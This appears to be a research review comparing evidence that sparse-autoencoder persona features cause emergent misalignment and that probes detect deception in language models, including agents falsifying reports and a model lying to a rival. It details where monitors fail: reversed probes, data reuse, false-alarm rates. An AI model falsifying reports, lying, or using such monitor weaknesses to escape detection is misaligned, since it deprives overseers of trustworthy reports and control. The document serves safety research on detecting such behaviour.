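In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after such training. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, steered the model with each one, and eventually kept ten. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters.

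*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) looked for similar features in four open models. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) tested probes trained on the difference between a model told to be honest and the same model told to be deceptive.

| | Wang and colleagues | Vetter and colleagues | Natarajan and colleagues |
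|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | a persona feature controls misalignment in GPT-4o | persona features control misalignment in four open models | probes can detect deception, if matched to its type |
| Selectivity | AUROC of 0.96 against harmless prompts and 0.93 against other jailbreaks | automatic descriptions and the web documents that activate each feature most | AUC of 0.37 to 0.98 for the baseline probe |
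| Causal effect | steering up causes misalignment, steering down suppresses it | the same, but not for every feature | not reported |
| Consistency | nine misaligned versions of GPT-4o, one SAE | four models, three kinds of training data, one seed | ten datasets, mostly one model |
| Data | 44 prompts for steering, 30,000 for selectivity | 8 questions with 30 answers each | 2,000 probes compared on validation data |
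| Controls | models trained on correct advice; steering with random features not reported in the main text | 50 random features per model | seven pairs of non-deceptive prompts, plus ordinary instructions |

(AUROC, or AUC for short, is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.)

OpenAI's evidence covers all three criteria, but some of it reuses data. The same 44 prompts helped select the features, set the steering strengths and produce the main scores. This reuse probably exaggerates the effects somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain them entirely, because Vetter and colleagues found similar features in other models with other SAEs.

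Vetter and colleagues also added the random comparison. In the three models for which they give averages, the chosen features produced misaligned answers 2% to 5% of the time at their best steering strength, compared with at most 0.2% for random features drawn from the same pool. The difference was highly significant for the features as a group, but only about a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment, so a claim about any one of them needs its own test. The strongest features in two of the models also failed to suppress misalignment across all the kinds of training data. Any claim that a feature works across questions is based on only eight questions, however many answers they sample.

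The probe study shows how an average across datasets can hide a failure on one of them. The baseline probe's average AUC was 0.689, but on one dataset it was 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers there as more deceptive than lies. It also flagged harmless fiction. Choosing the best of 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues chose and scored those probes on the same data. When they split each dataset in half, the probe that came first on one half also came first on the other half 45% of the time. That is much better than chance (6%), but this way of choosing could still often pick the wrong probe.

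Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of probing grades probes with no causal follow-up no higher than "proposed". That is fair for a claim about mechanism, but a monitor can detect deception from a signal that doesn't cause it. A probe used for monitoring needs accuracy on the right kinds of lies and a low false-alarm rate more than it needs an ablation test.

The persona feature became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, before the standard evaluation found any misalignment. That is a good reason to inspect the training data, even if the evidence about the feature is incomplete. Concluding that a model is safe because the feature's activation is low would need much stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues found that different kinds of bad data activated different features, so a model could be misaligned in a way that this feature misses.

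A high AUROC can also be misleading for a monitor. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% when the threshold allowed them on 1%. Even the 2% rate could be too high in practice. If honest runs have 20 turns, and each turn has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about a third of those runs will trigger at least one.

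### Is it enough for a feature to be useful?

Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge interpretability by results on well-chosen tasks. Joshi and colleagues summarise the proposal as picking proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, such as catching deceptive models. Internal measures, such as how well an SAE reconstructs activations or how convincing its feature descriptions are, give little evidence of whether anyone has understood the model.

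This approach can also avoid the loss of power that comes from requiring several tests to pass, because a team that measures how many lies a monitor catches can run one test of the outcome it cares about. The team also doesn't have to settle what a feature really represents. The *AgentDecept* probe, for instance, read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as that model processed transcripts produced by Gemini. The probe could help audit Gemini even though it revealed nothing about Gemini's own features.

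Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They point to model edits that stop working when someone rewords the prompt and to probes on SAE features that fail on new kinds of data.

In Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), for example, a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. With one version of the instructions for Llama-3.1-8B, two probes for the true bit were both 100% accurate in conversations with allies. In conversations with rivals, one probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other had 0.080, which means its ranking was almost completely reversed.

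In conversations with an ally, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either, and further testing on allies would not show which. A team that judged the probes by how useful they were in honest conversations would have rated them equally, and might have deployed the one that fails when the model lies.

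This objection applies more to a badly chosen task than to judging by usefulness, because testing against rival explanations exposes the problem immediately. A team that claims its probe reads what the model takes to be true has to test it on cases where the truth and the expected answer differ.

Jayabahu found that probes trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit perfectly in most of the set-ups tested. But the prompt stated the bit, so the probes may only have been reading a stored copy of it. When the model had to work out the bit itself, none of the set-ups produced reliable lying, so the probes' ability to detect lying could not be tested well.
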